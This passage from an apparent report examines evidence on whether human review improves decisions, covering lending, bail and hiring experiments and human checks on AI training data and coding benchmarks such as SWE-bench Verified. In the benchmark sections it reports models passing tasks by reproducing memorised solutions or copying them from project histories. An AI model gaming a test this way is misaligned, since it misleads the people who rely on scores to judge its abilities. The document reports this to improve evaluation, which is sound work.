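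Another safeguard is to test on low-stakes or reversible items first. Zalando's first experiment covered only the half of its managers' price changes that its software predicted would do worst, so blocking them was unlikely to cost much. Meta's system always sends developers' changes to open-source code, or to code covered by financial-reporting rules, to a human reviewer. Meta can also pause the automation for any use that causes an incident. *Application of a novel disinvestment research design*, the protocol for the weekend-services trial, includes monthly safety checks and rules for stopping the trial. An organisation can also keep its automated tests running throughout and make sure it can quickly undo any item that skipped review.

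Sometimes a test can be run without reducing the amount of review. Adams and colleagues report that thousands of code changes were waiting for review in some large groups at Meta. When reviewers cannot get to everything, some changes will go unreviewed or wait a long time. Choosing among changes of similar risk by lottery is no worse for anyone than leaving the choice to whoever happens to be free, and it lets the organisation compare changes that were reviewed with those that were not.

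Every safeguard limits what the test can show. If reviewers can exempt their most serious objections, the estimate leaves out the overrides most likely to prevent a disaster. If only minor code changes skip the review, a null result does not justify ending the review of major ones. The organisation will have to test the review of major changes with shadow reviews and planted errors that cannot take effect.

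## What field experiments on human discretion have found

Most field evidence on human discretion comes from lending, courts and hiring, because organisations there eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, a defendant was arrested again or a recruit stayed. In several studies, how far people could depart from an algorithm's output was random or nearly random.

Not all of the studies measure what human review adds, which requires comparing a person who sees the AI's output with the AI alone. Some compare a person alone with the AI, and others measure what the AI adds to a person's decisions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that an algorithm can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, for instance because the judges ignore it.

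### Car loans decided by a person or a machine

The largest experiment, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), compares people alone with software alone. At the end of 2012, an American company that buys car loans from dealers introduced software that could decide which loans to bid for and on what terms. Each application then had an equal chance of going to the software or to a human underwriter. Among about 140,000 loans, those the software chose earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

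Both percentages are relative. In early results from Jansen and colleagues, the human underwriters' loans earned about 26% of the sum invested in profit, and 23.5% of them defaulted. The machine therefore added 2 to 3 percentage points of profit and avoided about 1.6 defaults per 100 loans.

Applications were assigned at random, but the data contain only the loans the company bought. It competed with several other lenders for each one, so the borrowers in the machine's group may have differed from those in the human underwriters' group. The two groups contained about the same number of loans, which is reassuring but does not show that the borrowers were alike. Any difference matters little to the company, since choosing borrowers is part of an underwriter's job, but it makes it harder to tell why the machine did better.

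Some of the machine's advantage probably came from the human underwriters' incentives, so a different pay scheme might have removed part of the gap without any software. Human underwriters earned commission and offered interest rates about 0.44 percentage points lower than the machine's, which made their bids more likely to win. The company also restricted lending to risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters' loans clustered at exactly 125%, and in the early results those loans were 40% more likely to default within three years than the machine's loans at the same threshold.

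Underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex, risky ones. This counts against the common argument for human review that people are most useful on hard cases. But the underwriters never saw the machine's decisions, so the experiment did not measure what they would have added by reviewing them.

### Giving lenders more say over a score

Costello, Down and Mehta came closer to testing review in *Machine + Man* (2019). They worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. A neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends how much credit to give each one. A random half of the 428 suppliers received a slider, initially set at the recommended amount, which they could move up or down to reflect their own knowledge.

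Suppliers without the slider could already lend more or less than the machine recommended, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers who had the slider. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were larger on average than their cuts.

Suppliers with the slider had customers who paid more reliably and later had better credit scores. The whole improvement came from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference.

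Where suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained more orders. Discretion therefore worsened results on the measure the machine was built to optimise, but it may have been good for business. The experiment was too short to show which effect would be larger in the long run. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board, so the study was not fully independent.

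LendingClub, an American platform for personal loans, used an algorithm to set each borrower's interest rate and selected some borrowers for a human check. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used the platform's data from 2007 to 2020 to compare checked and unchecked borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The checked borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the human adjustments were better than the algorithm's rate alone at predicting who would default.

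A higher rate can also cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which changed rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers' risk. They concluded that reviewers had mostly recognised existing risk.

This is good evidence that the adjustments contained information about borrowers' risk, but weaker evidence that they improved lending, because reviewers could raise rates far too much and still raise them most for the riskiest borrowers. Woo and colleagues suggest that some of the increase came from excess caution, perhaps because reviewers feared blame or distrusted the algorithm.

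LendingClub selected borrowers for checks only partly at random. It picked some by chance even when they did not need a check, which implies that it checked others for a reason. Woo and colleagues call the variation quasi-random and match borrowers on their recorded profiles to make the groups comparable. Matching cannot remove differences that LendingClub could see but did not record.

Staff also verified information by hand and might contact an employer to confirm that a borrower worked there, according to Harvard D3, a research institute. Reviewers could therefore learn facts the algorithm lacked, which fits poorly with Woo and colleagues' explanation that people processed the same information differently. Harvard D3 also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification never completed it because they did not respond. A request for documents can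 change who gets a loan even if nobody exercises judgement. A company that added human judgement without this verification might benefit much less.

### Showing a judge the risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and eight other factors, comes with a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance decided whether the judge saw it. These percentages follow from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues:

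| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, algorithm recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required bail, algorithm recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total share required to pay bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but barely changed the overall use of bail. Whether the decisions improved depends partly on how many people had to pay bail needlessly, which the records do not show because of selective labels.

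The random assignment still reveals the change in needless bail. Let R be the share of all cases in which the judge released someone who then stayed out of trouble, and B the share with needless bail. R and B should add up to the same total with the recommendation (1) and without it (0), so:

B₁ − B₀ = R₀ − R₁

Court records contain R for both groups and show how many released people were arrested again, so researchers can calculate the change in both kinds of error. The method requires that the recommendation affect people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this changed their behavior.

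The recommendation made no significant difference to needless bail, new arrests after release or the two combined. It changed too few decisions to have a large effect. Recommendations have had more influence elsewhere. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. She found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

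The algorithm never set bail in this trial, so the researchers used its recommendations to compare the judge with the algorithm alone. When the judge released someone, the outcome is known whatever the algorithm recommended, and when both chose bail, their decisions were the same. The only uncertainty comes from the less than 10% of cases in which the algorithm would have released someone the judge did not. The researchers got a lower limit for the algorithm's errors by assuming that all of these people would have behaved well if released, and an upper limit by assuming that none would.

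Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm would clearly have imposed more needless bail than the judge. There was no clear difference in how many released people would have been arrested again. The better choice therefore depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. They did not find the algorithm preferable at any ratio they tested.

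The results were similar for Llama 3, a language model from 2024, which was also harsher than the judge. It received only the information that goes into the risk score, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file. The whole analysis covers about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method.

For a court that already uses the recommendations, the relevant comparison is between the algorithm alone and a judge who sees its output. In this comparison too, the judge imposed less needless bail than the algorithm would have. The judge released the person in 162 of the 335 cases where the algorithm recommended bail, and required bail in only 70 of the 613 cases where it recommended release. Human review in this court helped mainly by overriding recommendations for bail.

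### Whether overrides turn out better

Human review can also look good or bad on average because a few people's overrides are much better than everyone else's. Two studies compare individual decision-makers.

The first study covers 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three groups, and managers could still hire whom they liked. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the American economics research organisation NBER, reports that the test increased the time recruits stayed by about 15%. To measure the value of the managers' own judgement separately, the researchers looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired someone from the middle group over a higher-scoring applicant.

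Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers who appeared to make more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average, even when they chose from similar applicants. But the study did not randomise exceptions, so the managers who made many of them may have run workplaces that people leave sooner for other reasons. Length of employment is also an incomplete measure, since a manager might reasonably prefer a better worker who will leave sooner.

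In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States who saw a risk score and could override its recommendation. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This removed the effect of leniency, so any difference had to come from whom the judge chose to release.

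The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so their behaviour if released had to be estimated. This was possible because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90% of the defendants below a certain score, and 14% of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. Another judge releases 95% of a similar group, and 15% of those released do so. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group.

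On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, or about six of the 62 judges reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, did better.

These shares depend heavily on the extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues did not use the random assignment and assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Several other extrapolation methods gave results similar to the main ones. Most judges' overrides therefore probably did harm, but the size of the successful minority is less certain.

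The result seems to contradict Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm. This may be partly because the Dane County comparison did not hold the release rate fixed. The algorithm there recommended bail in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. An algorithm that recommends bail more often will also recommend it needlessly more often, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. With a more lenient threshold, the Dane County algorithm might have matched the judge. The tools also differed, since the eastern city had developed its own and updated it with data on local defendants.

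| Study | What varied, and how | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Person or machine, by lottery | Machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate | People did not see the machine's decisions, and they earned commission |
| Credit slider | More or less discretion, by lottery among 428 suppliers | Better credit outcomes for very obscure customers, worse ones for contested customers | Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the score |
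| LendingClub | Human check, partly by chance | Human changes to interest rates helped predict default | The check also gathered new facts and led some borrowers to drop out |
| Dane County bail | Whether the judge saw a recommendation, by lottery | No significant change in accuracy; the algorithm alone would impose more needless bail | Interim data, and no group in which the algorithm decided |
| Bail overrides | Which judge heard the case, nearly at random | Overrides beat the algorithm for 10% of judges | Relies on extrapolation, with only 62 judges |
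| Hiring exceptions | How often managers departed from a test, not at random | More exceptions went with worse hires | Managers and workplaces may differ in other ways |

### Why discretion helped in some cases

Private information is the most natural explanation for the successes. The suppliers did better with customers the machine had little data on, and LendingClub's reviewers could check facts with an employer. But access to extra information is evidently not enough, because the hiring managers and the car-loan underwriters could also learn things that the algorithms did not know, and their judgement did not improve outcomes.

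Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges used their extra information well. They trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. Judges who used their other information well should outperform the model imitating them. The successful judges did, but the unsuccessful ones did worse than the model, which suggests that whatever else they considered added mostly noise.

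The unsuccessful judges, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the successful judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These differences are only suggestive because the successful group had about six judges.

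Better feedback could explain why some people learn which information to trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research in which people who learned the correct answer after each case got better at recognising reliable information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that laypeople predicted reoffending relatively well in a laboratory study where they were told immediately whether they were right, and considerably worse in others without this feedback.

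Differences in feedback could explain some of the field results. A supplier soon notices when a customer pays late, while a judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But judges in the same court presumably received similar feedback, and only a few of them did better than the algorithm. None of the field studies varied feedback, so we can only guess how much it matters outside the laboratory.

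The suppliers changed the machine's recommendation most for obscure customers and for those they were competing over, but the changes improved credit outcomes only for the obscure ones. People may do well when they can choose where to intervene, but choosing different cases cannot explain why some bail judges succeeded and others did not. Successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so override rates could not have distinguished the two groups.

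Incentives explain several of the failures. The underwriters earned commission, the hiring managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, and the suppliers wanted sales, so each had a reason to make decisions that looked bad by the researchers' measure. The results suggest that discretion helps when people have relevant information that the algorithm lacks and are rewarded for using it to improve the outcome being measured.

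### What carries over to AI development

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's reviewers. An engineer may know that a database holds the only copy of a customer's records, which the coding agent has no way to find out. A reviewer who sees only what the model saw has less to add, and can add it only by checking more carefully. Developers should also compare individual reviewers, since an average can hide a few whose overrides are valuable. A reviewer with an hourly quota has a reason to approve items, much as the underwriters had a reason to win loans.

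The effect sizes in these studies do not generalize to pipelines that use current language models. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, whereas a current language model can read a whole case file or code repository, so the reviewer has less information that the model lacks. Bad outcomes were also common in these studies. Nearly a quarter of the car loans defaulted, and a quarter of the Dane County cases involved a new arrest. Overrides will probably do less good where faults are much rarer.

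Reviewers in AI development also have an advantage over judges and lenders, who must predict what a person will do. A programmer can run the code before approving it, and an annotator can look up the correct dose. People who forecast badly might check well, so the poor record of bail judges is not a good reason to abolish code review.

The benefit is harder to measure, however. A lender can eventually compare each decision with whether the loan was repaid, but a mislabelled training example has no separate outcome to check, because its effect on the finished model's behaviour is mixed with those of thousands or millions of other examples.

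## Human checks on training data and test sets

To measure the effect of a human check, a developer can build a whole dataset twice, once with the check and once without, since nobody can trace a model's behaviour back to one mislabelled example. For training data, the developer trains the same model on each version and compares the results. For a test set, the developer scores the same models on each version. Review is easier to switch off here than anywhere else in the pipeline, because the unchecked version can stay in the laboratory, where its errors harm nobody, and the same items can go into both versions, whereas a judge can decide each case only once.

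### Choices that decide the answer

Suppose a company scrapes 10,000 questions and answers, and its reviewers delete 2,000 of them. The company should compare a model trained on the remaining 8,000 with one trained on all 10,000, because it would have used all 10,000 without the review. If the first model is worse, the reviewers may have deleted good examples, or the model may have needed more data. To tell which, the company can train a third model on 8,000 examples chosen at random from the original 10,000.

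Comparing sets of equal size shows whether the check improves the data, but not whether it is worth its price. If scraping costs 5 cents per example and checking costs $1, the $10,000 spent on checking 10,000 examples could have bought another 200,000 unchecked ones. A checked set can therefore be better than an unchecked set of the same size but worse than one that cost the same.

The answer also depends on what reviewers do when they find an error. If a reviewer deletes an answer with a wrong dose, the model learns nothing about that drug, but if the reviewer corrects it, the model learns the right dose. Reviewers' labels can also guide a language model that then labels a million more items. In that case, the developer has to repeat the automatic labelling without the human labels, or the comparison will miss most of what the reviewers contributed.

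The last choice is which outcome to measure. Cleaner labels may not produce a better model, and a better score on one test may not mean a more useful model. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on equally good data will get slightly different scores. A developer needs to know how large those differences usually are before crediting a small gain to the reviewers.

### Human labels in a reward model's training data

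*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed ablation of a human data check. The company Skywork AI trained a series of reward models on preference pairs, each containing a conversation and two possible answers, one marked as better. It gathered 40 million pairs from public sources, many with unreliable labels, and used people and language models to sort them.

In the first stage, annotators labelled a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled a larger set, and for each new pair they saw similar pairs that people had already labelled. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. Wherever the reward model chose the wrong answer, the software fetched eight similar pairs for the next round of labelling. Where it chose correctly, the software fetched fewer:

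pairs fetched = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigned to the right answer. The software fetched one similar pair when p was 0.9 and four when p was 0.6. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and reward models sorted the rest without any people, leaving 26 million pairs in total. The human labels therefore influenced millions of pairs that no annotator saw.

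Liu and colleagues tested what people added by repeating the first round with different checks on the new pairs. Each version started from a reward model trained only on an initial set of pairs. The average score on tests of reward models rose by 0.1 points over the starting model when language models alone filtered the new pairs, which could be chance, and by 2.3 points when people filtered them. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points.

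A second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| Human check | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial pairs only) | 71.0 | |
| Annotators see the conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| They also see notes by a language model on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| They also follow the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different batch of pairs in each version so that they could not remember their earlier answers. Before the experiment, models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is smaller than that, so it may only reflect an easier batch. The full protocol's 3.2-point gain is much too large for differences between batches to explain.

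People who only read two answers and picked one may therefore have contributed nothing measurable. The full protocol required annotators to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, as long as they made the final judgement themselves. This fits the earlier finding that explanations help reviewers who can verify them. A developer who pays for human labels without giving annotators the time and tools to check anything could be paying for review that has no measurable effect.

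But the experiment did not test a language model using the same tools without a person, so it is unclear how much of the 3.2 points came from human judgement rather than the search engine. Liu and colleagues also could not afford to run the automatic labelling at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time. Models have improved greatly since, and the gain from automatic filtering would probably be well above 0.1 points today.

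The ablation covers only the first of the eight rounds. Repeating all of them would have taken too long, because each round depends on the one before. The effect of the human labels might have grown as later rounds built on them, or shrunk as the reward model improved. The scores measure how well a reward model picks the better of two answers, which is only an indirect measure of how well a chatbot trained with it behaves.

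The pipeline discarded about 14 million pairs, mostly because automatic checks disagreed with their labels. When the team reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back, the largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that correcting pairs can work better than deleting them. A wrong label is easy to correct when there are only two options. Nobody verified the reversed labels, so some are probably wrong, but enough were right to be useful.

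### The same money spent on people or on machines

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. For the synthetic pairs, one language model wrote the conversation and both answers, and another chose the better answer. These pairs cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

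The researchers trained three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of data. A language model then judged whether each trained model's responses were better than reference responses. Synthetic data did as well as human data or better at every budget where they tried both, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more added little or made the model worse.

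Human data required far more spending. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summaries for none. Small amounts of human data made one model worse at summarizing. It beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before any training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to its original rate.

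Price does not fully explain the result for summaries. The $13,000 bought 10,000 human pairs, and the same number of synthetic pairs would have cost about $194. Most of the benefit from the synthetic data came from the first $100 spent, so it seems to have done better even at roughly equal size. The two datasets differed in their answers as well as their labels, so the synthetic pairs may have done better because a better model wrote the summaries. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the summaries from the effect of who chose between them.

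The quality of human data also varies widely by source. One of the helpfulness datasets used Reddit votes to infer preferences, and all three models trained on it did worse than they had before training. Reddit users vote for comments that are funny or that they happen to see, and nobody had asked them to judge helpfulness. Another dataset came from annotators who followed written guidelines, and results improved steadily as more of its data was used. Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to vet a human source before treating it as a gold standard.

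The models in this study were small, including the one that wrote the synthetic answers. Synthetic data reached its ceiling early, but a stronger generator could raise that ceiling. Larger models might also make better use of human data, so the budget at which human data becomes worthwhile is uncertain. The price of human labels matters less, because the pattern held for every price from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair.

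Banerjee and colleagues also tried spending $13,000 on a mixture of human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. With one model, for instance, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of the summary comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

None of this measures the effect of human review, because people never checked the synthetic pairs. To test a review step, a developer would have to split a budget between making pairs and checking them. At the prices above, $400 buys about 39,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs, or 19,600 pairs and 154 human checks, which would cover fewer than 1% of the pairs. Correcting a few mistakes among those 154 would hardly affect the finished model. A check on that scale could help only if it improved more than the checked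 pairs, for example by revealing a systematic fault in the generator or by guiding later automatic labels, as in the Skywork pipeline.

### Examples people write and examples people check

An older paper, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), is sometimes taken as support for human checks. Ashok and May gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets, keeping the number of examples the same. Four of the datasets were for training models to judge whether a text supports a claim, and the other four were for training them to answer questions about a text. On almost all of them, replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more.

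Very small amounts of human writing prevented much of that loss. Among training sets of 5,000 examples, those with 125 human-written examples reliably led to better results than fully synthetic ones. The researchers also checked whether human examples helped only because people had written the test questions too, perhaps with the same habits. Human examples still helped when they trained models on some of the fact-checking datasets and tested them on others.

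They also estimated how many additional synthetic examples would give the same benefit as 200 human ones. On one fact-checking dataset, it took about 17,700, so human examples were the cheaper option there if each cost less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness data imply a ratio of nearly 130. At that ratio, 200 human examples would cost $260 and 17,700 synthetic ones about $180. The tasks are too different for this calculation to settle which is better value, but it shows how human data can seem essential when datasets of equal size are compared, yet overpriced when the comparison is at equal cost.

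These estimates vary widely. The average was about 1,200 extra synthetic examples for another fact-checking dataset and over 280,000 for a set of questions about fairy tales, though Ashok and May advise against taking the larger figure literally. The main synthetic examples came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but the pattern held with two stronger models of the time.

The more important limit for measuring review is that people wrote the human examples from scratch instead of reviewing synthetic ones. Human-written data can help because people phrase questions in ways a model would not. Ashok and May found, for instance, that the synthetic examples copied more wording from the source text. A reviewer who approves or rejects synthetic examples can remove errors or keep the better examples, but can't add that variety. The benefit of 125 human-written examples therefore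 doesn't show that checking 125 synthetic ones would help.

### A human check that left the findings unchanged

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of removing its own quality check, which researchers seldom do. The paper introduces REFINED-BIAS, a dataset for testing whether image-recognition models rely more on an object's shape or its surface texture. Software turned photographs into white outlines that showed only shape, or cut up and rearranged pieces of the surface to show only texture. People then inspected every picture and removed those that came out badly.

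The researchers later generated a dataset of the same size without this inspection and repeated their main analyses, and the findings held. Training methods meant to make models rely on shape still did so, and models that made better use of both shape and texture were still better at recognising ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the inspection isn't strictly necessary and that the process could run automatically.

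A null result like this depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Kim and colleagues looked at patterns across dozens of models, and a few bad pictures would lower all the models' scores without changing the patterns much. Someone who wanted the exact score of one model might still need the inspection. The result is also weak evidence about processes that produce more bad pictures than this one.

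The human choice of categories did matter. The researchers had picked 20 in which either shape or texture was distinctive, such as hourglasses and strawberries. When they used ambiguous categories instead, none of the four kinds of shape-focused training had a statistically significant effect on shape preference. They did not test whether software could have chosen the categories equally well. Still, a team with limited time for human review would have done better here to spend it on designing the dataset than on checking individual pictures.

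### Three experts for every test question

Checks on test sets have a more visible effect, because removing bad questions changes every model's score. SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from problems that developers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the problem report and the code, writes a fix, and is graded with tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. The model doesn't see these tests, and they can be unfair. In one task, they required a warning whose exact wording wasn't in the report.

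If a share b of the tasks is impossible and a model solves a share s of the others, then:

measured score = (1 − b) × s

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three of them reviewing each task separately. They rated the problem description and the tests on a scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

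Removing a task after a single objection catches more faulty tasks but also discards more sound ones. Suppose each reviewer spots 60% of the faulty tasks and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. If they err independently, three reviewers together catch 94% of the faulty tasks and discard 27% of the sound ones. This rule suits a test set, where losing a sound task does little harm as long as enough others remain, but it would work badly for approving loans.

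OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Part of this increase may have come from a shift towards easier tasks, since fewer of the tasks in the new set would take a developer more than an hour. But when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, scores still rose, most clearly among the easier tasks, where there was the most data. The human check therefore probably removed many tasks that no model could fairly have solved.

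The two scores also suggest that it removed some that could be solved. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o's score should have tripled to about 50%, because only 31.7% of the tasks passed the check. A rise to 33.2% implies that the model had solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks:

(16% − 0.317 × 33.2%) ÷ 0.683 = 8%

Some of these were presumably sound tasks that a cautious reviewer had rejected, and in others the model may have guessed what a vague description meant. OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict.

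If the check doubles every model's score, the ranking of models stays the same. But OpenAI also used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and a test that shows half their true ability could lead to a wrong decision.

Fairer tasks also don't guarantee that a high score means useful work. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluator METR compared the automatic grading of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed. The 2024 human check dealt mainly with tests that failed good solutions, and it left the opposite error, passing solutions that maintainers would reject, largely in place. METR warns that people who read the scores naively may overestimate how useful agents are without more human feedback.

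### Auditing the tasks that models fail

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name missing from the task description. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

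The audit found 82 faulty tasks among the 138 it examined (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the full set of 500 is faulty. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing. The tests for the other 362 tasks had accepted o3's solutions, so far fewer of them can have rejected every reasonable answer.

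The true share could be higher because a model can pass a flawed task. A lenient test may accept a wrong solution, and an audit of failures would rarely find such a test. A model may also pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail it had memorized from the project's later release notes.

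The audit also shows that the original reviewers caught at most 93% of the faulty tasks. They discarded about 1,160 tasks in 2024 and missed at least 82 faulty ones, so the rate would reach 93% only if every discarded task was faulty. Their real catch rate was probably lower, since some of the discarded tasks were sound and the audit covered only part of the set. However, the engineers in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard, which would make the original reviewers look worse than they were.

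Having three experts review each task had seemed thorough, and the faults they left mattered little while models scored 33%. Those faults became a serious problem once the best models approached 84%, the highest score possible without passing any of the 82 faulty tasks. A human check that is good enough for weak models can therefore become inadequate as models improve, even if the test stays the same.

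Some faults also arise after the check. The tasks come from public projects, and OpenAI found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Reviewers who read the tasks in 2024 could not have known that future models would train on them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

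### The tasks that nobody reviewed

The creators of SWE-Bench Pro also had people verify its tasks. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Software first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for signs of problems and flagged suspect tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

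| | Tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken by agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken by engineers | 249 | 34.1% |
| Not flagged, and not reviewed | 445 | 60.9% |

The engineers judged 49 more tasks to be broken than the agents and the researcher did. Much of the disagreement seems to concern tests that check too little. This was the main fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI considers the agents' labels conservative, which is plausible, but the engineers may have been too severe. They saw only tasks that the software had already marked as suspicious, and people who expect faults report more of them, as the experiments with rare targets showed.

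OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a figure between the results of the two reviews. In effect, OpenAI assumes that the software missed very little. If 10% of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken, the total would rise to between 34% and 40%. Comparing the two reviews can't show how many faults both missed, because neither covered the unflagged tasks.

Mixing 100 randomly chosen unflagged tasks into the engineers' queue would have solved both problems, and whatever the result, it would have been more useful than a third opinion on the flagged tasks. If the engineers had found faults in hardly any of the 100, that would have shown that the software missed few faulty tasks and that the engineers weren't marking everything they saw as faulty. If they had found faults in 30, somebody would have had to work out whether the software was missing faults or the engineers were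 reporting faults that didn't exist.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. It appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked what the task asked for. One task was to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests required a bug that the project's developers later fixed, so a correct solution would fail.

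A review by one person working with an AI is weaker evidence than a review by five engineers per task, and the author gives examples more than careful counts. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The estimate is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. Still, reviewing a random sample of 100 tasks raised serious doubts within a day, so OpenAI could have discovered with little effort that the test had problems before recommending it.

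Reading the tasks would not have revealed every problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Reviewers can find this fault only by checking how models arrive at their answers, because the task and its tests can both be sound.

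### How little a small sample proves

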